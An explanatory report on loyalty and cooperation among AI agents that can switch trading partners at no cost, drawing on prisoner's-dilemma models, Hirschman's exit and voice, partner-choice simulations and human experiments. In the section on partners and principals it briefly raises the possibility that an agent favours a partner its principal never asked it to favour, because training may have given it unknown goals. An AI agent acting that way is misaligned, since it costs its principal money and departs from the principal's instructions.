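# Loyalty and Stable Cooperation Among AI Agents That Can Change Partners Freely

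## What would loyalty mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Such agents have begun to do business with one another. According to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees for a week. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to the employees for approval. Agents like these may be able to switch partners far more easily than people or firms can, which raises the question of what would keep them cooperating. Loyalty is one familiar reason that people keep cooperating.

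Suppose a jam maker's purchasing agent orders glass jars every Monday. Before each order, it can ask any supplier's agent for a quote, and it can change suppliers without notice. It has agreed to give one supplier's agent an honest forecast of the firm's jar needs, and that agent has agreed to keep that many jars in reserve. This is an *alliance*, an agreement between two or more agents to help each other, which any of them can end. If the purchasing agent can leave and find another supplier with no fee, no wait and no mark on its record, it has *costless switching*. Now a rival offers the same jars for less. *Loyalty* means staying with a partner, and not exploiting it, when leaving or cheating would bring a greater immediate benefit.

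An agent can stay with a partner and still be disloyal by exploiting it. A purchasing agent might buy from one supplier for years while inflating its demand forecasts, so that the supplier carries spare stock at its own expense. The definition describes conduct and does not require any feeling of attachment, so it applies to a program whatever one believes about machine minds.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

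The jar alliance has a weak spot, because helping costs each side something. A supplier that knows how badly the jam maker needs jars can hold out for a higher price, and a supplier that reserves stock turns away other sales. Put the cost of helping at 1 and its value to the other side at 3. The purchasing agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
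|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both cooperate, each receives 3 and loses 1, which leaves 2. But either agent does better by defecting, or withholding its help, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if its partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if its partner defects. Both therefore defect and end with nothing. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The two-player version is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner an amount *b* greater than 1 (here *b* = 3). An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. When the prisoner's dilemma is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

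Suppose the two agents can deal only with each other, week after week. The jam maker might close or switch to plastic tubs, so the arrangement will not last for ever. The *continuation probability*, written δ, is the chance that a partnership survives to the next round if neither side ends it. Suppose also that both agents follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other side defects, and refuse from then on. An agent that keeps to the rule expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which sums to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects today gets 3 now and 0 in every later round. Keeping to the rule does at least as well when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. For any *b*, the condition is δ ≥ 1/*b*. With δ at 0.9, a partnership lasts ten rounds on average, and an agent expects 20 from keeping to the rule, compared with 3 from defecting. The threat to refuse is credible because an agent whose partner will never cooperate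 again gets 0 by refusing and −1 by cooperating.

Repetition makes cooperation possible here but does not guarantee it. Defecting from the first order onwards is also an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing course alone. The calculation also depends heavily on a cheat earning nothing in later rounds, which happens only because it has nowhere else to go. If it can start afresh with a partner that knows nothing of its past, it escapes punishment, and there is no equilibrium in which all agents cooperate fully from their first meeting.

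Much human business depends on *relational contracts*, informal agreements that no court enforces and that hold because both sides value the future relationship. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) doubt that AI agents will fit easily into such agreements. People fill the gaps in them with shared norms and settle imbalances with money, whereas developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served.

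### Habit, cost and disposition

When the purchasing agent reorders from the same supplier for the fiftieth time, an observer cannot tell why from the orders alone.

Loyalty in an AI agent may be habit. Google's *Getting Started with Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, a tutorial for developers, describes a purchasing agent that orders burgers from one seller's agent and pizza from another's. The developer writes the two sellers' addresses into a settings file. Left alone, an agent with that setup would keep ordering from the same two sellers indefinitely, but it wouldn't be turning down better offers, because it would never see any.

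An agent may also stay with a partner because leaving is difficult. If a new supplier takes three weeks to approve an account, an agent that needs jars on Monday will stay with its current supplier. It will leave once the delay is removed.

The remaining possibility is a disposition to stay with a partner even when leaving would be more profitable. The agent has a lower quote from a rival and could switch at no cost, but it reorders from its old partner anyway. This disposition could come from training, or from an owner's instruction not to leave a reliable supplier for a saving of less than 5%. It need not be unlimited, and a 40% saving might still lead the agent to switch.

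A purely self-interested agent can seem to have this disposition when it is only calculating carefully. With δ at 0.9, it gives up an extra 1 today to protect its income in later rounds. Its conduct fits the definition of loyalty, because it would have gained more at that moment by cheating. But if δ falls to 0.2, cooperating is worth 2.5 and cheating is worth 3, so the agent cheats. The dispute over whether AI agents need loyalty is largely about how far well-designed rules can get self-interested agents to cooperate without it.

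### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the best-known account of why staying can be useful in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When the quality of a firm or organisation declines, its customers or members can leave or complain, responses he called *exit* and *voice*. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. Voice takes time and effort, so when a substitute is readily available, most people leave. The first to leave are often those who care most about quality and whose complaints would have been most effective.

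In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps such people from leaving for a while. This doesn't fix anything by itself, but it gives their complaints time to work. He thought loyalty was most useful where it seems least reasonable, when a nearly identical rival is available. He did not want people to stay forever, because the possibility that they will leave is part of the reason to heed their complaints.

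Suppose the reserved stock in the jar alliance comes up short one Monday. A purchasing agent that can switch freely buys elsewhere, and the supplier's agent learns only that no order arrived. An agent that stays can report that the shortfall was 200 jars and that the forecast had gone out on time. In an article first published in 1974 as a follow-up to his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the detail that voice supplies with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He added that exit may not even show that customers are unhappy. When unhappy customers move among equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

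AI agents could make that circulation more common. Hadfield and Koh point out that companies may deploy copies of the same agent, so errors recur across firms. The jam maker's agent might leave one supplier because that supplier's agent botched a reservation, then switch to another supplier whose agent is a copy of the first supplier's and makes the same mistake.

Hirschman's argument has two limits when applied to AI agents. His customers can hardly cheat the brand they buy, so his theory is about leaving and explains little about exploitation. It also assumes that somebody can act on a complaint. If the supplier's agent keeps no record between orders and no person reads its logs, complaints achieve nothing, and a purchasing agent that stays to make them is merely putting up with bad service.

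In the follow-up article, Hirschman also admitted that he had too readily assumed in the book that exit was costless wherever loyalty was absent. A firm that buys a specialised part often spends considerable time and money teaching the supplier to make it, and would have to do so again with a replacement. The supplier would lose whatever it put into learning. Both therefore have reason to talk before parting, even without loyalty.

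### What makes an AI partner replaceable

Software can cut much of that expense. In *The Agent Network*, Mihaela van der Schaar proposes a shared infrastructure on which agents with different owners find one another and bargain, "forming and dissolving alliances as needed". Several of the components it would need already exist.

An owner can copy an agent by starting another with the same instructions. In Anthropic's experiment, the company used one interview with each employee to write instructions for that employee's agent. It then ran the agents in four separate markets at the same time, only one of which led to a real exchange of goods.

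Agents can also open new accounts with very little effort. IAB Tech Lab, a technical standards body for online advertising, publishes software for an agent that buys advertising space from sellers' agents. According to its *A2A Client (Conversational Protocol)*, the buying agent opens an account by sending the seller a one-sentence request, without first establishing a connection. The request must include an identifier for the advertiser. A second account under the same identifier would still belong to a known customer, so opening one would not by itself give a cheat a clean record.

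Changing the underlying model is an even smaller change. In Google's tutorial, one line of code sets the model for each seller's agent, but the effect can be large. Anthropic gave some participants its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku sold one participant's broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Across items that Haiku sold in one market and Opus in another, Opus got $3.64 more on average, where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale. One party to an alliance can thus keep the same name while its behaviour changes, and the other party may not notice.

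Common protocols, which are shared formats for messages between programs, remove another obstacle to changing partners. Google's purchasing agent and its two sellers run on three different development frameworks but trade through one protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A). Each seller publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The advertising buyer in IAB Tech Lab's *Ad Buyer Agent* can reach sellers through A2A and two other protocols, so a seller that supports any of the three is a possible replacement.

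Even in these systems, an agent that switches partners still loses something, most obviously shared context. In IAB Tech Lab's design, the seller stores the state of the conversation, and the buyer sends a reference number to pick up where the two left off. A rival seller doesn't have that state, so the buyer has to explain its requirements again. This matters little for an order of plain glass jars, but a jar the two sides have spent a month designing is close to Hirschman's specialised part.

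Integration also takes work. With the common format, Google's developer doesn't have to write a custom connection for each seller, but must still enter each seller's address by hand. In the tutorial, the sellers' cards start with a placeholder address that outside buyers can't use, so someone has to correct it and redeploy the agent. This is an hour's work for a person, and perhaps less for a coding agent.

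Advertising systems also check unfamiliar agents. Under IAB Tech Lab's *Agent Discovery*, the people who run a seller's agent keep a register of other agents and assign each a trust status. The organisation also runs an industry-wide registry, and PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10 with Amazon* reports that a company's domain name, legal entity and privacy-compliance identifiers must all match before its entry is approved. Hadfield and Koh note that general identity and registration systems for AI agents do not yet exist. Proving identity can also get a buyer better terms. Under the tiers in *Seller Agent*, the selling-side counterpart of the advertising software, a buyer that has not proved its identity sees a price range and gets no discount, while an identified advertiser sees exact prices and gets 15% off.

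Present systems therefore come close to letting agents switch partners freely, but some obstacles remain. Free switching is still the right case to study, because those obstacles are mostly design choices. One marketplace could waive the identity check or make conversation histories portable, while another could deliberately lengthen its approval process. Any of these changes would alter how long agents stay with their partners without changing how disposed an agent is to stay when it would benefit from leaving.

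### The partner and the principal

The jam maker's agent has obligations to both its ally, the supplier's agent, and the jam maker, whom economists call its *principal*. On a day when cheating would bring in 3 and cooperating would bring in 2, staying loyal to the supplier's agent costs the jam maker 1.

Whether that is a failure of duty depends on what the principal wants. One participant in Anthropic's market, Mark, asked his agent to be nice and avoid haggling, because the other traders were his colleagues. Another, Brian, told his to bargain hard and open with low offers. A generous concession would have suited Mark but not Brian. A principal can also deliberately choose to have its agent be loyal to a partner. Hadfield and Koh observe that people who delegate bargaining to an AI agent can, in theory, choose its preferences much more freely than they could choose a human delegate's. A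 jam maker that expects to need jars for ten years might well pick an agent that is somewhat reluctant to leave its supplier.

A partner should be careful about how much it relies on that reluctance. The jam maker can rewrite the instruction or change the model overnight, so a supplier that counts on the purchasing agent's loyalty is counting on the jam maker's. The principal faces the opposite risk, that the agent may favour a partner when nobody asked it to, because developers cannot be sure what goals training has given it.

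## Does cooperation survive when a partner can be left at no cost?

When agents can switch partners freely, one that cheats loses only its current partner and has another by the next round. Cooperation can survive this, but in most known solutions new partners must at first withhold some of the benefits of cooperation from each other.

### A market of strangers

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara modeled this problem in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009). Their model has a very large population of agents. Those without a partner enter a matching pool, which pairs them at random. Each pair plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma, sees the result and decides whether to continue. If either agent wants to leave, both return to the pool and have new partners by the next round. Chance also ends some partnerships that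 both agents wanted to keep. New partners know nothing of each other's past. The paper's motivating examples are workers who shirk, quit and find another employer, and borrowers who default and move to another city.

In their notation, δ is the chance that one agent survives to the next round, so a pair survives with probability δ². In this report, δ is still the chance that the pair survives. Because an agent always finds another partner, the useful comparison is between average payoffs per round over many partnerships.

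Suppose every agent cooperates in its first round with any stranger, whatever it plans to do in later rounds. One agent now tries *hit-and-run*: it defects on its new partner, leaves, and does the same to the next. Every new partner cooperates, so it gets *b*, the highest payoff in the game, in every round. Each of the others gets only *b* − 1 in its first round with a partner, because both cooperate, so its average must be below *b*. Hit-and-run therefore does better, and cooperating with every stranger can't be an equilibrium (Lemma 1 of the paper). If *b* is 3, hit-and-run earns 3 a round and steady cooperation earns 2.

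The usual threats don't deter defection when a partner can leave at no cost. An agent may plan to refuse all help after a defection, or to answer each defection with one of its own (*tit-for-tat*), but the defector leaves before either plan takes effect. So in any equilibrium, at least some agents must defect in their first round with a new partner.

Universal hit-and-run is itself an equilibrium. If every partner is going to defect and leave, cooperating costs 1 and brings nothing back.

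### Making a fresh start costly

The remedy is a *trust-building phase*. For the first *T* rounds with a new partner, both agents defect, and each stays only if the other does. They build trust by staying together through these rounds. From round *T* + 1 they cooperate, and either leaves as soon as the other defects. In the jar example, the supplier's agent would reserve no stock for a new buyer in the first week, and the buyer would share no forecast.

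The phase works because a cheat has to go through it again. Take an agent in a partnership that has reached the cooperative stage. Cheating raises today's payoff from *b* − 1 to *b*, a gain of 1. The cheat then spends *T* rounds with a stranger and earns 0 in each. Had it stayed honest, its partnership would have survived to the next round with probability δ, to the one after with probability δ², and so on, and each of those rounds would have been worth *b* − 1. (If chance breaks up the honest agent's partnership, that agent must start again too. Chance would break up the cheat's new partnership just as often, so from then on the two are level.) Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

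(*b* − 1)(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) ≥ 1

Dividing by *b* − 1 and adding 1 to both sides gives the condition in its neatest form:

1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ *b*/(*b* − 1)

With no trust-building phase, *T* is 0 and the left side of the condition is 1. The right side is always above 1, so the condition fails for every *b*, as Lemma 1 implies.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, prove the same result in another form, *b* ≥ (1 − δᵀ⁺¹)/(δ − δᵀ⁺¹). If *S* is the sum on the left of the condition above, that condition rearranges to *b* ≥ *S*/(*S* − 1). Since *S* equals (1 − δᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − δ) and *S* − 1 equals (δ − δᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − δ), their ratio is the expression that Graser and colleagues give. Their appendix adds 1 to every payoff, so mutual defection is worth 1 instead of 0, but this changes neither the gain from cheating nor the loss that follows. They also show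 that if the condition fails for some *T*, no equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy can begin cooperating that early, whatever punishment it uses.

The phase reduces what honest agents earn, because they must repeat it whenever chance ends a partnership. A partnership gets past its first *T* rounds with probability δᵀ, and the same fraction of the population's rounds are cooperative. The agents therefore earn δᵀ of what they would if everyone always cooperated.

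If δ is 0.8, a partnership lasts five rounds on average. When *b* is 3, the right side of the condition is 1.5. One round of trust-building makes the left side 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is enough, and the agents keep 80% of the full gain. When *b* is 2, the right side is 2, so one round is not enough. Two rounds make the left side 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, and the agents keep 64% of the full gain.

| *b* | δ | Shortest phase that works | Average per round if honest | Average per round from cheating as soon as the phase ends | Share of the full gain kept |
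|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 round | 1.60 | 1.33 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 rounds | 0.64 | 0.52 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 round | 1.98 | 1.49 | 99% |

In long partnerships, agents lose little of the gain from cooperation to trust-building, only 1% at δ = 0.99 and *b* = 3. In short ones they can lose almost all of it. As *T* grows, the left side of the condition approaches 1/(1 − δ), which exceeds *b*/(*b* − 1) only when δ is above 1/*b*. This is almost exactly the threshold that applied when the two agents could deal only with each other. The option to leave therefore hardly changes when cooperation is possible, but it reduces how much the agents gain from it. With *b* at 3 the threshold is 1/3, and at δ = 0.35 the agents need three rounds of trust-building and keep only 4% of the gain.

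Under this condition, a trial period for AI agents deters cheating only if the help an agent misses during the trial is worth about as much as what it could gain by cheating later. A buyer's agent that could complete ten one-jar trial orders in a minute, and then place its full order, would lose almost nothing by cheating a supplier and starting again with another. A record of successful small transactions may be evidence of an agent's competence, but it is weak protection against an agent that plans to cheat and leave.

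Two new partners might agree to skip the phase, since both would gain if they could trust each other at once. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider a version of this in which newcomers to the population recognise one another by a new message and shorten the phase among themselves. If the newcomers' arrangement must also withstand cheating, such messages can shorten a needlessly long phase to the shortest one that works, but they can't eliminate it, because a hit-and-run agent would send the same message.

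### Waiting, gifts and bad matches

A trust-building phase is one way to make a fresh start worse than an established partnership. Cheating gains an agent 1 today but, with probability δ, ends a partnership that would otherwise have continued. To deter cheating, any method must therefore make starting again worse than continuing by at least 1/δ, which is 1.25 when δ is 0.8.

Economists had met the same problem in labour markets. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara draw on Shapiro and Stiglitz's (1984) explanation of unemployment, in which workers stay honest because someone who loses a job for shirking may not find another straight away. The same logic applies to the jar market. Suppose *b* is 3, δ is 0.8, and every agent sits out one round between partners. An honest agent earns 10 from an average partnership of five rounds and then waits one, averaging 1.67 a round. A hit-and-run agent earns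 3 in one round and then waits one, averaging 1.5. Everyone can now cooperate from the first meeting. But honest agents have to wait too, and leaving a partner is no longer free.

An agent's payoff after leaving a partner also matters. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb gave players a fixed payoff for living alone after a break-up, with no new partner to follow. In their example, mutual cooperation was worth 3 a round and mutual defection 1. If living alone was worth more than 3, nobody stayed in a partnership. If it was worth less than 1, the option to leave made little difference and defection could persist. If it was worth between 1 and 3 and partnerships were likely to last, the option helped cooperation because an agent could leave a defector without a heavy loss.

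A gift at the start of a partnership can replace the wait, an idea that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara credit to Carmichael and MacLeod (1997). The gifts have to be wasteful, meaning worth less to the recipient than to the giver. If they were worth the same to both, swapping them would leave neither agent worse off, and an agent could still profit by cheating one partner after another. If each agent instead loses a net 1.5 at the start of every partnership, an honest agent in the example averages 1.7 a round and a hit-and-run agent averages 1.5.

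With any of these devices, agents earn less than the maximum payoff. If all agents behave alike, they can earn no more than 1.75 of the possible 2 at these values. With a trust-building phase they earn slightly less, 1.6, because the phase has to last a whole number of rounds.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara discovered that a population can sustain cooperation without a uniform trust-building phase if its members use different strategies. In one of their examples, an agent gets 55 from mutual cooperation, 60 from cheating a cooperator, -1 from being cheated and 0 from mutual defection. Nearly nine agents in ten cooperate from the first round and leave if their partner defects. The rest defect once and then cooperate with any partner that did the same. When an agent that cooperates from the start meets one of the others, it loses 1 and the partnership ends. This risk deters agents in good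 partnerships from cheating, because a cheater has to find a new partner and may then be cheated itself. The average payoff is about 54, compared with just under 50 if everybody goes through one round of trust-building.

The mixture corrects itself because late starters find more victims and do better when early cooperators become too common, and the reverse happens when early cooperators become too rare. This requires the payoff from cheating to be only slightly higher than the payoff from cooperating. With *b* at 3 and δ at 0.8, late starters earn more than early cooperators whatever the proportions, so the early cooperators would die out.

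### When leaving raises cooperation

The option to leave rules out the least demanding forms of cooperation and makes agents give something up to sustain the rest, but it also lets an agent get away from a cheat. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, ran evolutionary simulations to find out which effect is larger.

Their strategies were *finite automata*, small machines with a handful of internal states that each have one output (cooperate, defect or leave). The partner's last action determines which state comes next, and the automaton returns to its starting state with every new partner. Given enough states, automata can approximate any strategy, so the researchers did not have to guess which ones would matter. Each population had 100 members. From time to time a copy of one agent replaced another, and agents with higher payoffs were more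 likely to be copied. About once for every 250 replacements, a mutation altered an automaton at random. As in the original model, agents knew nothing about a new partner.

Graser and colleagues ran the simulations with and without the option to leave, for values of *b* from 1 to 6 and of δ from 0.01 to 0.95. Cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it at every combination of *b* and δ, and 42% higher on average over the whole range.

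They warn against attaching any deeper meaning to that figure, because it depends on their somewhat arbitrary decision to stop at *b* = 6. The difference would have been larger if they had stopped at 5 and a bit smaller if they had gone on to 7. The direction of the result is more robust than its size, and it held when they changed how mutations worked. The figure is also relative. Even at the most favourable combination of *b* and δ, average cooperation with the option to leave was 78.5%.

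The populations also did not settle into cooperation permanently. While everyone cooperates, an agent that has lost the ability to punish defectors does as well as the others, and such agents can become common by chance. Defectors then exploit them, and cooperation collapses. Graser and colleagues prove that every equilibrium can be invaded in two steps like these, whether or not agents can leave. The 42% therefore reflects how much of the time a population spends cooperating. The option to leave increases this time by shortening the periods of universal defection and by making some cooperative populations harder to undermine.

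Populations escape universal defection more easily when agents can leave, because staying can act as a signal. In a population of defectors, an agent that defects and immediately leaves does no worse than anyone else, so such agents can become common by chance. Suppose a few agents then defect in the first round, stay if their partner stays, and cooperate from then on. They lose nothing against agents that leave, because the partnership ends before they cooperate. When two of them meet, both stay and both benefit. This route works for any δ, whereas the corresponding route without the option to leave requires that partnerships be likely enough to last. In simulations at δ = 0.9, populations with the option to leave escaped universal defection sooner.

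### How cooperators find one another

Graser and colleagues compare two strategies, *c*₁ and *g*₁, to explain why leaving can also protect cooperation once it exists. Agents using either one defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate afterwards. The strategies differ only when the partner defects after the first round, in which case an agent using *c*₁ leaves, and an agent using *g*₁ stays and defects for the rest of the partnership.

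*g*₁ punishes a lone defector more severely than *c*₁ does. Suppose one agent that always defects enters a population of *g*₁ agents, with *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8. It exploits its partner once and then earns nothing until chance separates them, for an average of 0.48 a round. Among *c*₁ agents, its victim leaves and it can exploit a new partner, so it averages 1.33. Both averages are below the residents' 1.6.

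The comparison changes when defectors are common. Agents that use *g*₁ remain tied to whatever partner the pool gave them. Agents that use *c*₁ keep their cooperative partners and drop the others, so the defectors in the pool increasingly meet one another. This is *assortment*: cooperators have cooperative partners more often than chance would give them. Nobody needs to recognise a cooperator in advance, because good partnerships last and bad ones don't. Applying the payoff formulas of Graser and colleagues to a population that is half defectors gives these figures:

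| The other half of the population uses | Cooperators whose current partner is a cooperator | Cooperators' average per round | Defectors' average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*₁ (punishes by defecting) | 50% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| *c*₁ (punishes by leaving) | 74% | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Defectors also earn slightly more among agents that leave, but cooperators gain more from the sorting than defectors do, and which strategy spreads depends on the difference in their earnings. At these values, *g*₁ agents earn more than defectors only once they make up more than an eighth of the population, while *c*₁ agents need to make up about a twentieth. When the two kinds of cooperator compete in a population that includes defectors, *c*₁ does better wherever cooperation eventually wins. Graser and colleagues prove this for all values of *b* and δ.

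The advantage disappears if agents that never punish completely replace the *c*₁ or *g*₁ agents before the first defector arrives. The two populations are then equally defenceless, because leaving protects cooperation only while some agents are still willing to leave.

Researchers call the general mechanism *conditional dissociation*, meaning that an agent decides whether to stay with a partner after seeing how that partner behaved. *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021) cites a 2010 paper by Izquierdo and colleagues as an early source and applies the idea to groups. Conditional dissociation doesn't necessarily drive out defectors; *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) cites earlier work in which they persist alongside agents that leave them.

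Changing partners separates cooperators from defectors only if the changes depend on how agents behave. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, show this for agents that learn by trial and error, shifting after each short series of games towards whichever action has brought more reward. The researchers imposed the rules for changing partners. The population learned to defect both under a rule that split every pair after every round and under one that kept every pair together. Neither rule sorted agents by conduct, and the agents couldn't retaliate, so nothing rewarded cooperation. They couldn't retaliate because, at any given time, each had a single probability of cooperating, whatever its partner had done. The result for permanent pairs therefore doesn't contradict the case of two agents that can deal only with each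 other and can answer defection with defection.

A rule that keeps a pair together only if both cooperated could raise cooperation, provided the agents already differ enough in their willingness to cooperate. Over two games, *b* times the variance in that willingness has to exceed twice the cost of cooperating. If all agents are equally cooperative, losing a partner is no punishment, because the next one will be just as cooperative. That may be a concern where many firms deploy copies of one agent. The opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, works equally well over two games. It keeps defectors paired with each other, so an agent that cooperates is more likely to get a better partner next time.

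Agents can also learn to sort partners themselves. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), self-interested agents that could choose their partners learned to play tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation, while those with randomly assigned partners learned to defect every time. A marketplace that rotates partners on a schedule is more like random assignment than partner choice, even though agents change partners often under both rotation and choice.

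### Leaving as a defence against manipulation

Being able to leave also limits what a partner can do to an agent. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies let one player force a fixed relation between the two players' total payoffs, whatever the other player does. A player could use such a strategy to ensure it always gains more from cooperation than its partner.

The preprint *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) proves that a player loses unilateral control in the standard prisoner's dilemma if the other player can leave after any round. The controlling player has to offset rounds that favour its partner with later rounds that don't. A partner that is free to leave can take a favourable round and go before the later round that offsets it.

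A player keeps some control only if it cooperates with the same probability in every round, and only over a relation that also involves how long the partnership lasts. In Kangas's model, leaving brings no payoff and no new partner, so this result applies within one partnership and can't show whether a market of such agents would cooperate.

### Errors, groups and recognisable strangers

Agents never make mistakes in the models of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara and of Graser and colleagues. A *c*₁ agent leaves after a single defection, so if a network fault made an honest supplier miss one delivery, the partnership would end and both sides would have to build trust again. These models can't be used to determine whether an agent should forgive such a lapse.

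They also deal only with pairs. In a larger group, an agent that leaves because of one defector abandons the cooperators too. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors’ intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, conclude that the best rule for such groups is to stay together only if all members behave alike, which means that defectors also leave mixed groups.

*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) allows for both groups and errors. In its simulations of three-player groups, cooperation reached about 94%. But players can't leave for a new group. They can only sit out a round for a safe income and then rejoin the same group. The result therefore provides little evidence about hit-and-run defectors, who exploit their partners and then move on to new ones.

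In the pairwise models, each agent has one partner at a time, so an agent that cheats loses its partner but becomes free to take another. An agent that can run copies of itself can serve many partners at once, so it doesn't need to drop one to gain another. If new partners were plentiful, such an agent would lose by cheating everything it could have gained from continuing that partnership, much as it would if the two agents had nobody else to deal with. Graser and colleagues likewise suggest that letting agents hold several partners might strengthen the effect of partner choice.

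Finally, agents in these models cannot tell why a stranger is in the matching pool. The stranger may be new, chance may have ended its last partnership, or it or its partner may have cheated. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that agents would do better if they could distinguish even some of these cases, since they could then skip the trust-building phase with agents that had not cheated.

In a 2006 paper by Eeckhout, people use a trait such as skin colour to decide whether to cooperate at once with a stranger. Everyone can end up better off on average than under the best rule that treats all strangers the same, even though the trait doesn't predict who will cheat. AI agents could use a partner's developer or underlying model in the same way, and an agent treated with suspicion for this reason would have done nothing to earn that distrust.

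## What does loyalty add when people are free to leave?

Self-interested agents can cooperate without loyalty if they hold back at first with every new partner. But the models behind this result leave out much of what people value in a loyal partner. People expect such a partner to cooperate more readily, keep promises that no court would enforce, overlook honest mistakes and help in a crisis. Experiments have tested some of these expectations, while others rest mainly on argument. All of them concern people, who cannot copy themselves, have no instructions that a partner could read and rarely change character suddenly.

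### Keeping the same partner

Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, compared lasting partnerships with ones that the rules broke up. At a laboratory in Brussels, 188 people played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing when the game would end. Of the 188, 92 kept the same partner throughout and 96 got a new partner every round. Mutual cooperation paid each player 3, and mutual defection paid each 1. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Each payoff is 1 higher than in the jar example, where *b* is 3.

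People cooperated less when their partners kept changing. The researchers grouped participants by what they experienced most often. With a fixed partner, 30 people experienced mostly mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection and 32 a mixture that leaned towards cooperation. With changing partners, 76 of 96 fell into groups in which mutual defection was more common than mutual cooperation. Participants earned an average of €10.61 with a fixed partner and €7.85 with changing ones, according to a preprint of the same paper.

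Earnings also varied much more among people with a fixed partner, because a lasting partnership could settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. About a third of these people spent most of the game in partnerships that produced little, and they could not leave. Two of them went through 50 rounds of mutual defection before cooperating in the last 25. They eventually benefited from staying together, but people who could leave would probably have done so long before.

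Having a fixed partner gave people a reason to respond to each other. When asked afterwards whether the other player's previous move had influenced them, 80% of those with a fixed partner said yes, compared with 52% of those with changing partners. People with changing partners could see what each new partner had done against someone else in the previous round, but this did not make up for the lack of future rounds together.

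The experiment is good evidence that repeated dealings encourage cooperation, but only weak evidence that loyalty does. People could not leave a fixed partner, so none of them turned down a better offer in order to stay. Those who cooperated may simply have feared retaliation in the next round.

For AI agents, it is also less obvious what counts as the same partner. If fifty copies of a supplier's agent share one memory, the purchasing agent can deal with a different copy each Monday and still have the same partner in every way that matters here. But it may have a new partner if the supplier retrains its agent during the relationship, even if the agent's name stays the same.

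### Choosing whom to leave

Forced rotation ends good and bad partnerships alike, whereas people who can choose tend to end the bad ones. In a 2011 experiment, David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis compared forced rotation with free choice. Each participant had several neighbours in a network and, in every round, either paid to benefit all of them or paid nothing. Cooperation declined over time both when the researchers reshuffled the network at random after each round and when the links never changed.

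In two other versions, the researchers picked some pairs of participants after each round. One member of each pair learned how the other had just behaved and could cut the link between them, or create one if none existed. Cooperation still declined when 10% of pairs were picked, but it stayed high when 30% were. People tended to cut links to defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

Permanent links supported cooperation less here than fixed partners did in Brussels, probably because participants had to treat all their neighbours alike. Someone who wanted to retaliate against one defector had to stop helping the cooperators too. Cutting a link let them respond to the defector alone.

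Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2018), in *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, also found that cooperation in pairs rose strongly when partnerships formed by mutual consent, because people could build lasting, reciprocal relationships. In a version where participants could also talk in a common chat room, the transcripts showed that promises were important for both forming and maintaining partnerships. Participants often stayed even though they were free to leave, but staying with a good partner was usually also in their interest.

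A third party can also do the sorting. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran a group social dilemma with 1,024 people in 64 networks and added simple software agents to some of the networks. When these agents intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, although each agent used only local information. A marketplace for AI agents could presumably offer a similar service to traders with no inclination to be loyal.

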